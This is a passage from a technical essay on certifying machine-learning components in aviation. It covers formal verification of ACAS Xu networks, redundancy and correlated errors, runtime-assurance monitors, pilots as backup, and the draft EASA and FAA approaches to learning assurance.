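These properties concern a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the whole system prevents near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

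Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before giving them to the network, so that a computer can run the network on every possible input. It starts from all the near-collisions, divided into 1.27 million groups, and works backwards second by second to see whether any could have started with the aircraft far apart. It usually took no more than a minute to find near-collisions that also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one, an intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned the aircraft back into that path.

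Bak and Tran could prove the version with rounding safe only under narrower conditions, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than an airliner cruises. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, the original system had a near-collision.

Simulation would probably have missed that case. Developers had originally evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking, and found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch. The aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of these near-collisions.

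### Using the table as the specification

Engineers can also compare the networks with the table they replace. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* divides the inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box, it tries to prove that the network only gives advice that the table gives at one of the corners. Where the proof fails, that part of the table stays on board, and the aircraft uses it instead of the network.

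They did this only for two aircraft at the same height flying at fixed speeds, which they considered usually the worst case, and that left 304,000 boxes. Fast bound propagation took about 15 minutes, and slower tools needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not settle. Covering all speeds would require about 37 billion boxes. EASA's *MLEAP Final report* also includes ACAS Xu among its test cases, with the aim of producing a model that fits the tables completely.

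The infeasibility argument fails most clearly in this kind of case. That argument is about how many hours someone must watch a component when it is treated as a black box. Here the network has only a few inputs, each with a definite meaning, and the table specifies the answer it should give in every situation. If engineers prove that the network agrees with the table in every box where the aircraft uses it, nobody has to estimate how often it disagrees. They still have to show that the table's advice prevents collisions, as they would without the network.

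Some low-dimensional functions have no such table, but engineers can still write useful properties for them. Vidot's thesis with Airbus, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), examines a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The estimate should be monotonic, so a brake in worse condition, for example, should never shorten it. Vidot calculates upper and lower bounds on the share of the input space where the network breaks this rule. Engineers can use the bounds to judge how much of the space needs another safeguard. The share is not a failure probability, because an aircraft might spend most of its time in a small part of the space.

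### Larger networks, smaller regions

The 2026 competition also included networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with branching and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Some of its results on larger networks were:

| Network | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace's estimators of a part's remaining life | 400 to 800 sensor values | 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples in 62 problems |
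| VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights | 150,528 pixel values | 18 proofs in 18 problems |
| A simplified YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 colour image | 66 proofs in 72 problems |
| Two small vision transformers | 32 × 32 colour image | 123 proofs in 200 problems |

The size of the region often matters more than the size of the network. In the example with two heights, the narrow ranges kept each unit on one side of zero, so no branching was needed. Most units in a large network also stay on one side of zero if the input changes only slightly. The VGG16 problems all concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel.

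Proofs become harder as the changes grow, even for networks that developers have trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues tested two such networks of the same design on small photographs. One classified 84% of the original photographs correctly, and the tool could prove that 66% would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. The other classified 57% correctly, and the tool could prove that 35% would stay correct for changes of up to 8 steps.

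### No formula for a runway

A proof needs a precise statement of what it should prove. For the ACAS Xu networks, "the intruder is directly ahead" is a range of angles. Nobody has a similar definition of the images that contain a runway, so engineers cannot ask a tool to check all of them. They usually prove local robustness instead. For a chosen image *x* and a small number ε, this means that

the network gives every image *x*′ the same answer as *x*, provided no pixel differs by more than ε

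This rules out adversarial examples within that distance, which testing cannot do. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ variants in which no pixel changes by more than one brightness level, and a proof for that distance covers them all. But the next image from the camera will almost certainly not be one of them, because a passing cloud can change most of the pixels by much more than one level.

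Developers still need statistics to draw conclusions about new images. Proving local robustness around every image in an error-free test set only adds protection against small disturbances and doesn't change the limit on ordinary errors. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness. If a network misclassifies a river as a runway, a proof might show that it will keep doing so when the pixels change slightly.

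Some proofs describe disturbances by their physical cause, but the disturbances can still be tiny. One set of problems in the competition concerns cameras on indoor robots and allows movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels that far in about a seventh of a microsecond.

Research on vision-based landing faces the same limits. A neural network can locate key points in an image, such as a runway's corners, which are then used to estimate the aircraft's position. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a runway-image dataset paper, cites work that proves robustness for such networks. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies them against joint specifications, which cover the points together. Joint specifications matter for landing because the estimated position depends on all the corners. If all four shift two pixels to the left, the runway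 appears to have moved, whereas errors in different directions may partly cancel.

A proof about locating the runway's corners would cover only part of a landing system. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a typical system in which one stage finds the runway and crops the image, another locates the corners, and a third calculates the position. If the first stage cuts off part of the runway, a proof about correctly cropped images does not apply. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) finds that engineers cannot apply formal analysis directly to learned behaviour, and proposes studying the network's internal features instead.

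Researchers have partly worked around the missing definition by adding a second network that generates the images. One set of competition problems uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene, and the steering network responds to that image. A verification tool can treat the two networks as one with only four inputs. Several tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) also builds on generative models.

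Such a proof covers every image that the generator can draw, but not the real taxiway. If the generator never draws puddles or another aircraft's shadow, the proof does not apply to images that contain them. Engineers would have to show that the generator leaves out nothing important, which is the same difficulty they face with simulators.

### Between the proof and the aircraft

Littlewood and Strigini made this objection more generally in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Bak and Tran's proof, for example, does not apply if the intruder turns or a sensor gives a false distance. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problems at the time. A network that provably agrees with an approved table comes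 close to what they had in mind.

They also warned that proofs can contain mistakes, and that finding one does not reveal the product's true failure rate. Verification tools do make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one answer. The winner had one penalised answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

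Some false proofs may also have gone unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the overall winner reported 123. The people who set these problems had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof there. ACT received ten penalties on other problems. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

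Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A network adds thousands of numbers, and two processors may add them in different orders. If a proof shows that "clear of conflict" loses to a turn by a very small margin, rounding could reverse the result on the aircraft. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks for accumulated error do not guarantee correct results.

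Engineers can deal with this by requiring a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error, which they must calculate for the computer that will fly. If there are few enough inputs, engineers can instead round the input values to a grid, as Bak and Tran did, and run the installed program on every grid point.

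## Can monitors, backups or duplicates carry the burden?

Hardware engineers can meet the limit of one failure in a billion flight hours with parts that fail far more often, as long as a backup is very likely to work when the primary part fails. A designer could try the same with a network too large to verify by adding a second network, a conventional monitor or an attentive pilot.

### Two channels and one percent

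Suppose two networks look for the runway separately, and a catastrophe happens only if both fail in the same flight hour. If they fail independently, each may have a failure rate of

√(10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

That is about one failure in 32,000 hours. Showing that rate at 95% confidence takes about 95,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft could fly in less than six months.

If the second network also fails on 1% of the occasions when the first one does, the rate of joint failures is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, about 300 times too high. To stay within the limit, the second network may fail on only one in 32,000 of those occasions. To confirm this, testers would have to see the first network fail about 95,000 times without the second failing too, which would take three billion hours at one failure per 32,000 hours.

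A second copy of the same frozen model shares every error, so it protects only against a broken processor or cable. The nuclear industry has the same problem with ordinary code. According to *GURU* (2026), operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that redundant equipment fails together mainly because of software faults in identical copies.

Butler and Finelli considered a system in which three different programs vote, and which fails if any two are wrong at once. If each program runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs, the probability of system failure during a one-hour mission is about 10⁻⁸ when the programs fail independently, but could be anything from zero to about 1% when they don't. To establish a very low failure rate for the system, testers would have to show that each pair of programs has a joint failure rate at least as low, and no feasible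 test can do that.

A long test can also miss dependence between failures. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, a joint failure would occur about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in 10 million hours, there would still be a 92% chance of seeing none in a 100-year test. Experiments can therefore refute independence for unreliable programs but cannot confirm it for very reliable ones.

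### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known refutation is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), for which Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an older, heavily tested program.

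The programs were good, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 7 per 10,000 inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them, though less than one joint failure would be expected by chance for that pair.

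Some parts of the problem were hard. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

They limit their conclusion to this application. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, say that voting among three of these programs would still have improved reliability considerably on average. They also mention flight-control and railway-signalling systems with different software versions that have proved very reliable in long use.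 But they doubt that anyone can work out how much a particular system has gained from using different versions, because judging how far the versions depend on one another is about as hard as testing the whole system as a black box.

Voting among programs written by AI coding agents also seems to reduce failures, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites one study in which voting among three such programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, the gain was less than half of what independent failures would predict.

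### Do different networks make the same mistakes?

Separately trained networks may have even more in common than separately written programs, since developers often use the same public images and similar designs. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran up to five different detectors on the same driving-simulator images and counted the objects that all of them got wrong, including false detections. The last column below shows the result expected if the detectors' errors were independent and every detector were as accurate as the first.

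| Detectors | Wrong in all of them | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.03% |

The second detector was wrong on roughly half of the objects that the first got wrong, compared with the 1% assumed in the runway example. Giving one detector the views from five cameras left 9.7% of objects uncovered, so four extra cameras helped about as much as one extra detector. Dissimilar designs generally shared fewer errors. The best pair were both wrong on 7.1% of objects, while two versions of the same design, YOLO, were both wrong on 15.6%. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) also found that errors were strongly correlated between similar image classifiers and less correlated between some dissimilar ones.

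A different model design does not help if the image lacks the necessary information. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten kinds of model to identify land cover from an aerial image that records about 200 wavelengths of light. All ten got the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels wrong, even after the researchers had repeated the training five times. In one repeat, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that every model missed were the same confusion between two kinds of land cover. A system that raised an alarm when the models disagreed would often have missed these errors.

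Medical images give a similar result. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) tested five network designs on photographs of skin lesions. All five misclassified 823 of the images, whereas chance would have produced between zero and three such cases.

The networks in these experiments all make errors far more often than once in 32,000 hours, so we cannot tell from the results how often two excellent runway-finding networks would fail together. But the results make it hard to assume that as few as one in 32,000 of one network's failures would coincide with a failure of the other.

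Designers can reduce the overlap by using different kinds of sensor. A radar still measures distance when low sun blinds the camera. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that this does not protect against some faults. Software can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and a calibration fault can shift a sensor's measurements while the sensor still appears healthy.

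*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs with two networks. The networks have different designs, and different people developed them in different programming languages with images from different flight simulators. A conventional program compares their answers and withholds the result if they name different signs or place the sign in positions too far apart. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that two Level D networks can together support a Level C function. Their argument depends on how differently the networks were made, and it raises the function by only one level. They set the comparison so that the system would be available just over 95% of the time. Interruptions that frequent are tolerable in an aid to taxiing, but less so in a system that has to land the aircraft.

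### A simple partner for a complex component

In some designs, engineers can multiply two numbers without assuming that two channels fail independently. Burns and Littlewood describe a complex channel, which will eventually fail, and a channel so simple that it may contain no fault at all. If the simple channel is fault-free, the system survives every failure of the complex one. If it is not, the worst assumption is that it fails whenever the complex channel does. Therefore

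joint failure rate ≤ failure rate of the complex channel × (1 − *P*)

where *P* is the probability that the simple channel is fault-free. With a learned component that fails once in 100,000 hours and *P* = 0.9999, the result is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Testers could show the first number in 300,000 failure-free hours. The second is Rushby's rough figure for Level A software, which depended heavily on a guess. With *P* = 0.9, the learned component could fail only once in 100 million hours. Burns and Littlewood also warn that an assessor's estimates of the two numbers may not be independent, for instance if both rest on the same misunderstanding of the requirements.

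The usual way to build such a pair is the Simplex architecture, which GURU credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A runtime monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary. If it is, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller, which engineers have verified in advance.

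ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), sets out this approach for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that this level must be higher than that of the complex function, and that the monitor needs trusted inputs. For example, a monitor that gets the aircraft's altitude from the network it is checking would not detect an error in that value.

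How good must the monitor and backup be? If the learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, they may together fail to save the aircraft only once in a million such failures:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

| Learned component fails once in | Failure-free hours to show this at 95% | Failures that monitor and backup may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 1 in a million |
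| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 1 in 100 |

To show by testing that a monitor misses no more than one dangerous failure in a million, testers would need to see it catch about 3 million in a row. If the network fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, collecting that many failures in service would again take three billion hours. Testers could feed the monitor bad commands much faster on the ground, but they would have to know that those commands resembled the network's real failures.

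The design is attractive because engineers do not have to rely on testing for the monitor and backup. Both can be ordinary code, which authorities already accept based on development assurance, and engineers may also be able to prove formally that a simple enough monitor is correct.

### Dangers that instruments can measure

A monitor of this kind works best when conventional instruments can measure the danger. Suppose a learned controller must never bank the aircraft beyond 45 degrees. If the aircraft rolls at no more than 10 degrees per second and the backup can stop the roll within one second, the aircraft will bank at most 10 degrees further after the switch, so the monitor must intervene at 35 degrees. Engineers can check this calculation, and it holds for every possible network because it does not depend on why the network is rolling the aircraft or whether it has done so before.

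*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks safety while it runs, so the backup does not need to be verified in advance. In a case study of F-16 aircraft, the system provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands.

A backup also needs a safe action to take. Schweiger and colleagues mention a simulated taxiing system in which a monitor could slow or stop an aircraft that used a learned component to follow the centre line. An aircraft on the ground can usually stop, but one that is about to land has to climb away or find the runway by other means. In some cases the backup can supply the right answer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes collision-avoidance networks that come with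 a table correcting every known error, which is possible because the right answer is known at every grid point.

Schweiger and colleagues report that certified backups are possible only where a traditional algorithm exists and can reliably judge the learned component, a condition that perception often does not meet.

### Knowing what the network failed to see

Suppose the runway-finding network locks on to a parallel taxiway. The aircraft descends smoothly towards it at the right speed, with its wings level. It is not close to any limit of its flight envelope, so a monitor that checks speed and bank angle does not intervene. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states the problem formally. A controller may be provably safe when it receives the true state of the world, but the proof gives no guarantee once a neural network supplies that state.

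To catch the mistake, the monitor needs its own evidence of where the runway is. It could compare the network's output with GPS and a map of the airport, which would have caught the error when Daedalean's system mistook the river for a runway. But if GPS is accurate only to about 10 metres, the monitor has to tolerate disagreements of that size, so it would miss smaller errors that matter close to the ground. It would also miss a lorry parked on the runway, because the lorry is not on the map. The monitor could catch more errors if it always had a better source of position, such as a certified instrument landing system, but then the aircraft would hardly need the network to find the runway.

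Another approach is to check the image instead of the answer. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each new image differs from the training images and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Daedalean added this kind of check after its flight tests. The designer has to choose the threshold, and a stricter one catches more bad images but also rejects more good ones.

Cino and colleagues' results show this trade-off in a simpler check, a filter that detects blur. At one threshold, the filter missed 39% of the blurred skin photographs and rejected 26% of the good ones. At a stricter threshold, it missed 17% but rejected 37%. The experiment was small, since the doctors had flagged only 18 images as too poor to diagnose, and blur is only one reason a network can fail. But a runtime monitor that missed 17% of dangerous failures would reduce their rate only from one in 1,000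 hours to about one in 6,000.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss many of the network's errors. Test-set errors occur on images from the same source as the training images, which the detector is supposed to accept. The detector would also flag unfamiliar scenes that are not dangerous, and each of these false alarms would force the aircraft to rely on its backup. Engineers therefore still have to measure how many of the network's dangerous errors the detector catches, which requires a large collection of such errors.

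### The pilot as backup

Pilots already back up many aircraft systems. The FAA's guidance allows a safety assessment to take credit for the crew's corrective action if the pilots can take it in the time available, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other safety tasks. This credit can greatly lower the assurance level a learned component needs. Dmitriev and colleagues assign Level D to their sign reader when it only informs pilots, who keep watching the taxiway and stay in full control. If it can warn of a hazard or apply the brakes automatically, they assign Level C. If the aircraft taxis by itself, the level rises to B or A.

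A landing leaves the pilot much less time than taxiing. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second on a normal three-degree path is about 16 seconds from the ground at a height of 60 metres. If the pilot needs five seconds to notice wrong guidance and start to climb, the aircraft descends another 18 metres in that time. A pilot may react quickly to an alarm, but if the network gives wrong guidance without a warning, the pilot has to notice the error unaided.

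Pilots may also stop checking a system that is nearly always right, a tendency called overtrust. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year with a network that fails once in 1,000 hours will see a failure about every 15 months. If the network fails once in 100,000 hours, most pilots will never see it fail in a 20,000-hour career. Improving the network therefore gives pilots less reason to expect a failure and less practice in dealing with one.

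A human backup is not fully independent of the network either. Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 lesions that every network had misclassified and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists were right in 29.6% of their assessments of the misclassified lesions and 66.2% of their assessments of the rest. They had not seen the networks' answers, so excessive trust in the networks cannot explain the difference. Cino and colleagues suggest that the misclassified images were harder to diagnose, partly because some were of poor quality. Fog and glare could similarly affect both a pilot and a camera.

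However, people and networks also make many different mistakes. *LAION-C* (2025) compares their errors on distorted images using kappa, which is 0 if the errors coincide no more often than chance predicts and 1 if they coincide completely. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. If a person and a network each got one image in ten wrong, a kappa of 0.3 would mean that the person also got 37% of the network's misclassified images wrong, rather than the 10% expected if their errors were independent. The person would still catch most of the network's errors. In Daedalean's Florida flights, the pilots could see the runway after sunset when the system could not.

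Whether that is good enough depends on how much the assessment relies on the pilot. For Daedalean's system, having a pilot watch the runway raises the permitted rate of wrong guidance from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If every missed error destroyed the aircraft, the pilot could miss no more than one in 10,000 without exceeding the original limit. That may be realistic on a clear day, when the pilot can see that the aircraft is not lined up with the runway, but it is much less plausible in fog, when the pilot sees no more than the camera does and needs the guidance most.

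## What do aviation authorities accept instead?

None of these methods can yet show that a runway-finding network fails less than once in a billion hours, but companies are already asking to put learned components on aircraft. Authorities are extending development assurance to cover data and training, and for now are keeping learned components out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

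EASA calls the extended version learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the European and American approaches from the viewpoint of three manufacturers. It quotes EASA's definition, under which developers take planned steps to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and cope well enough with new and disturbed inputs. In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a component trained on samples would perform adequately on previously unseen operational data.

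### Two Vs side by side

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. On the way down, they turn system requirements into detailed requirements and then into code. On the way up, they test the code and then the system, each against the requirements at the same level. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. The first V ends with a trained model that developers have checked on an ordinary computer, so they can reject a poor model before anyone adapts it to aircraft hardware. The second ends with the program installed on the aircraft.

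For a runway-finding network, the developer would start by describing who will use the system, for what task and in what conditions. The description might say that a pilot monitors the guidance during daylight approaches to paved runways in clear weather. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer must then define the operational domain of the learned component in finer detail, with a range and a distribution for each parameter. "Daylight" might become a range of sun heights and directions. EASA does not prescribe how to find the parameters. When Werner and colleagues applied their own method to a collision-avoidance system, they obtained a more detailed definition than others had produced for the same use. Every later step depends on this definition, and different teams can disagree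 about what the domain contains.

Next, the developer writes requirements for the data, checks the images against them, and keeps records so that an auditor can trace each version of the model back to its data.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers to rely on the training process as little as possible and to concentrate their evidence on the frozen model. A developer who wants credit for the training tools must qualify them, which means showing that they can be relied on.

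The developer then verifies the trained model on independent data. This step includes measuring its errors, testing it with noise and in adverse conditions, and calculating a generalisation bound, although such bounds usually guarantee very little for deep networks.

During implementation, engineers convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer, and the conversion can change the model's outputs. For example, if they store weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits each to save memory, the possible values are about 0.008 apart, so nearly every weight changes slightly. EASA wants developers to document such changes and show that they do not make the model worse.

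Finally, engineers run the program on the target hardware, compare its answers with the trained model's, and test the whole system against its original requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can compare the answers only after integrating the software and hardware items. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it must work out which earlier evidence still applies.

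| Step | What developers can measure | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | The range and frequency of each listed condition | Whether the list contains every condition that matters |
| Data requirements | Images per condition, label errors found | Whether the images represent service |
| Training | Errors on training and validation images | Whether the design and settings suit the task |
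| Verification of the trained model | Error rate on the test set, sensitivity to noise | Whether the remaining errors are tolerable |
| Implementation | Differences from the trained model's answers | Whether those differences matter |
| Verification on the target hardware | Processing time, differences that remain | Whether the tests resemble flight |

Although every step produces numbers, only verification on independent data estimates how often the component will be wrong on new inputs. Better data and a faithful conversion make that estimate more believable, but the size of the test set still limits how low an error rate can be shown.

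### Where the drafts stop

EASA also sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems may decide or act automatically under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a system that only advises a pilot is at Level 1 however dangerous its bad advice would be.

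Europe's rules for learned components are still drafts. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist. Its worked examples, which include a landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing, apply the guidelines only in part.

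The first proposed regulation, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote it in response to the European Union's AI Act requirements and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to publish its responses to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

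In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the paper to cover Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts.

The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are jointly writing a standard that could fill the role of DO-178C. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Both authorities take part in the committee, which began work in 2019. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA. At the time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases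 are due in June 2027.

The draft standard covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and only up to Level C. If the hazard assessment calls for a higher level, developers cannot use it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. They also quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no Level A or B items. Developers cannot avoid this limit by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because EASA does not reduce the level for that.

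The draft standard could cover Daedalean's system if a pilot watches the runway, because undetected wrong guidance then normally requires Level C. It would not cover the system if it lands the aircraft itself.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has started from individual projects instead of a general framework. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expects the existing regulations to be adequate for frozen models, because they require a system to perform its intended function safely without specifying how engineers must build it. But the FAA accepts that the existing software guidance does not work for learned components. Applicants therefore agree the missing methods with the agency in an issue paper, a document written for one project.

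The roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. It also acknowledges that engineers may be unable to identify a learned component's anomalous behaviour, which makes the effects of a failure hard to analyse. The FAA wants to gain experience where mistakes do less harm. It says Level D may be appropriate on a small drone, even for systems whose failure could lead to a loss of control.

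The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace system that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose this function for a first trial because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function needs only Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational domain, the data and the training, along with the test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper.

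That agreement settles what evidence Collins must provide, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe the adviser as in service. The adviser is also an unusually easy case, because the older algorithm can supply the right answer for as many test inputs as Collins wants.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals in Europe by the end of 2025. In its September 2026 account, EASA names no approved product and describes assistance to aircrew as still being explored. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa is in service, and the FAA says machine learning produced the risk models of the ACAS X family. But those systems look up their advice in tables, so ACAS Xa is at most a borderline example of an approved learned component. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor EASA reports an approved learned component at Level A, B or C.

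The two authorities also disagree about the joint standard. EASA's main worry is whether it will be ready in time for the European rules. The FAA objects that it emphasises the development process over the finished model. At meetings with industry, the FAA has listed properties that applicants should specify and then demonstrate on the deployed system:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
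- what the model does inside and outside its operational domain
- its expected error, and the statistical confidence in that figure
- how much a small change in the input alters the output
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

*FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

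### Runway signs at Level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tested how far a developer could get with existing standards. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, checked an early version of their runway-sign reader against the 11 development and verification objectives that DO-178C sets for Level D. This version used a single network to find signs in small camera images.

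Dmitriev and colleagues generated most of their images with a flight simulator at four airports and kept 500, of which 150 were for testing. They added about 50 real images from cockpit videos. The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs correctly, and it exceeded 99% on the combined test images. They concluded that a developer can meet all the necessary Level D objectives. They left out steps that are the same for any software, such as loading the program onto the aircraft's computer.

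To satisfy the objectives about requirements, they counted the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them. This follows the standard's wording, but such a review cannot reveal requirements hidden in the images.

The test was small and not entirely independent. When the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images, the researchers studied its mistakes, added data and tested again. This revealed real problems, including too few images of certain conditions and misplaced labels, but it also turned the test set partly into training data.

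Even a network that is 99% accurate gets one sign in 100 wrong. If an aircraft passes 20 signs per flight hour, the network makes a mistake every five hours on average. To keep uncorrected mistakes below one in 1,000 hours, the limit for a minor failure condition, the pilot must miss no more than one in 200 of the network's mistakes. This is plausible if the pilot is reading the signs anyway.

DO-178C suffices at Level D largely because it requires little there. From Level C upward, developers must also verify detailed requirements and measure structural coverage, and Dmitriev and colleagues find both problematic for a neural network. They list substitutes they were still evaluating, including a second, dissimilar network, neuron coverage, statistical sampling of scenarios, and an alarm for when neuron outputs leave the range recorded in normal tests.

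### Three properties instead of a checklist

Another option is to drop the objectives that do not suit neural networks. Engineers from the FAA, NASA and industry developed the Overarching Properties for this purpose, as an alternative to following a fixed standard. An applicant would have to show that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is the behaviour that people actually want.
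- **Correctness:** the product behaves as specified in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the specification does not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant chooses the evidence. For a network that compresses a collision-avoidance table, the table could define the intended behaviour. A proof that the network agrees with the table would establish correctness and leave little room for harmful extra behaviour. The applicant would not have to report a meaningless structural coverage figure.

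A runway-finding network gains much less. Its specification is partly implicit in the images, nobody can prove it is correct on real scenes, and reviewers cannot find the parts that respond to a white terminal. Under the Overarching Properties, the developer could skip unsuitable tests but would still lack the evidence those tests were meant to provide.

### Good practice or evidence of rare failure?

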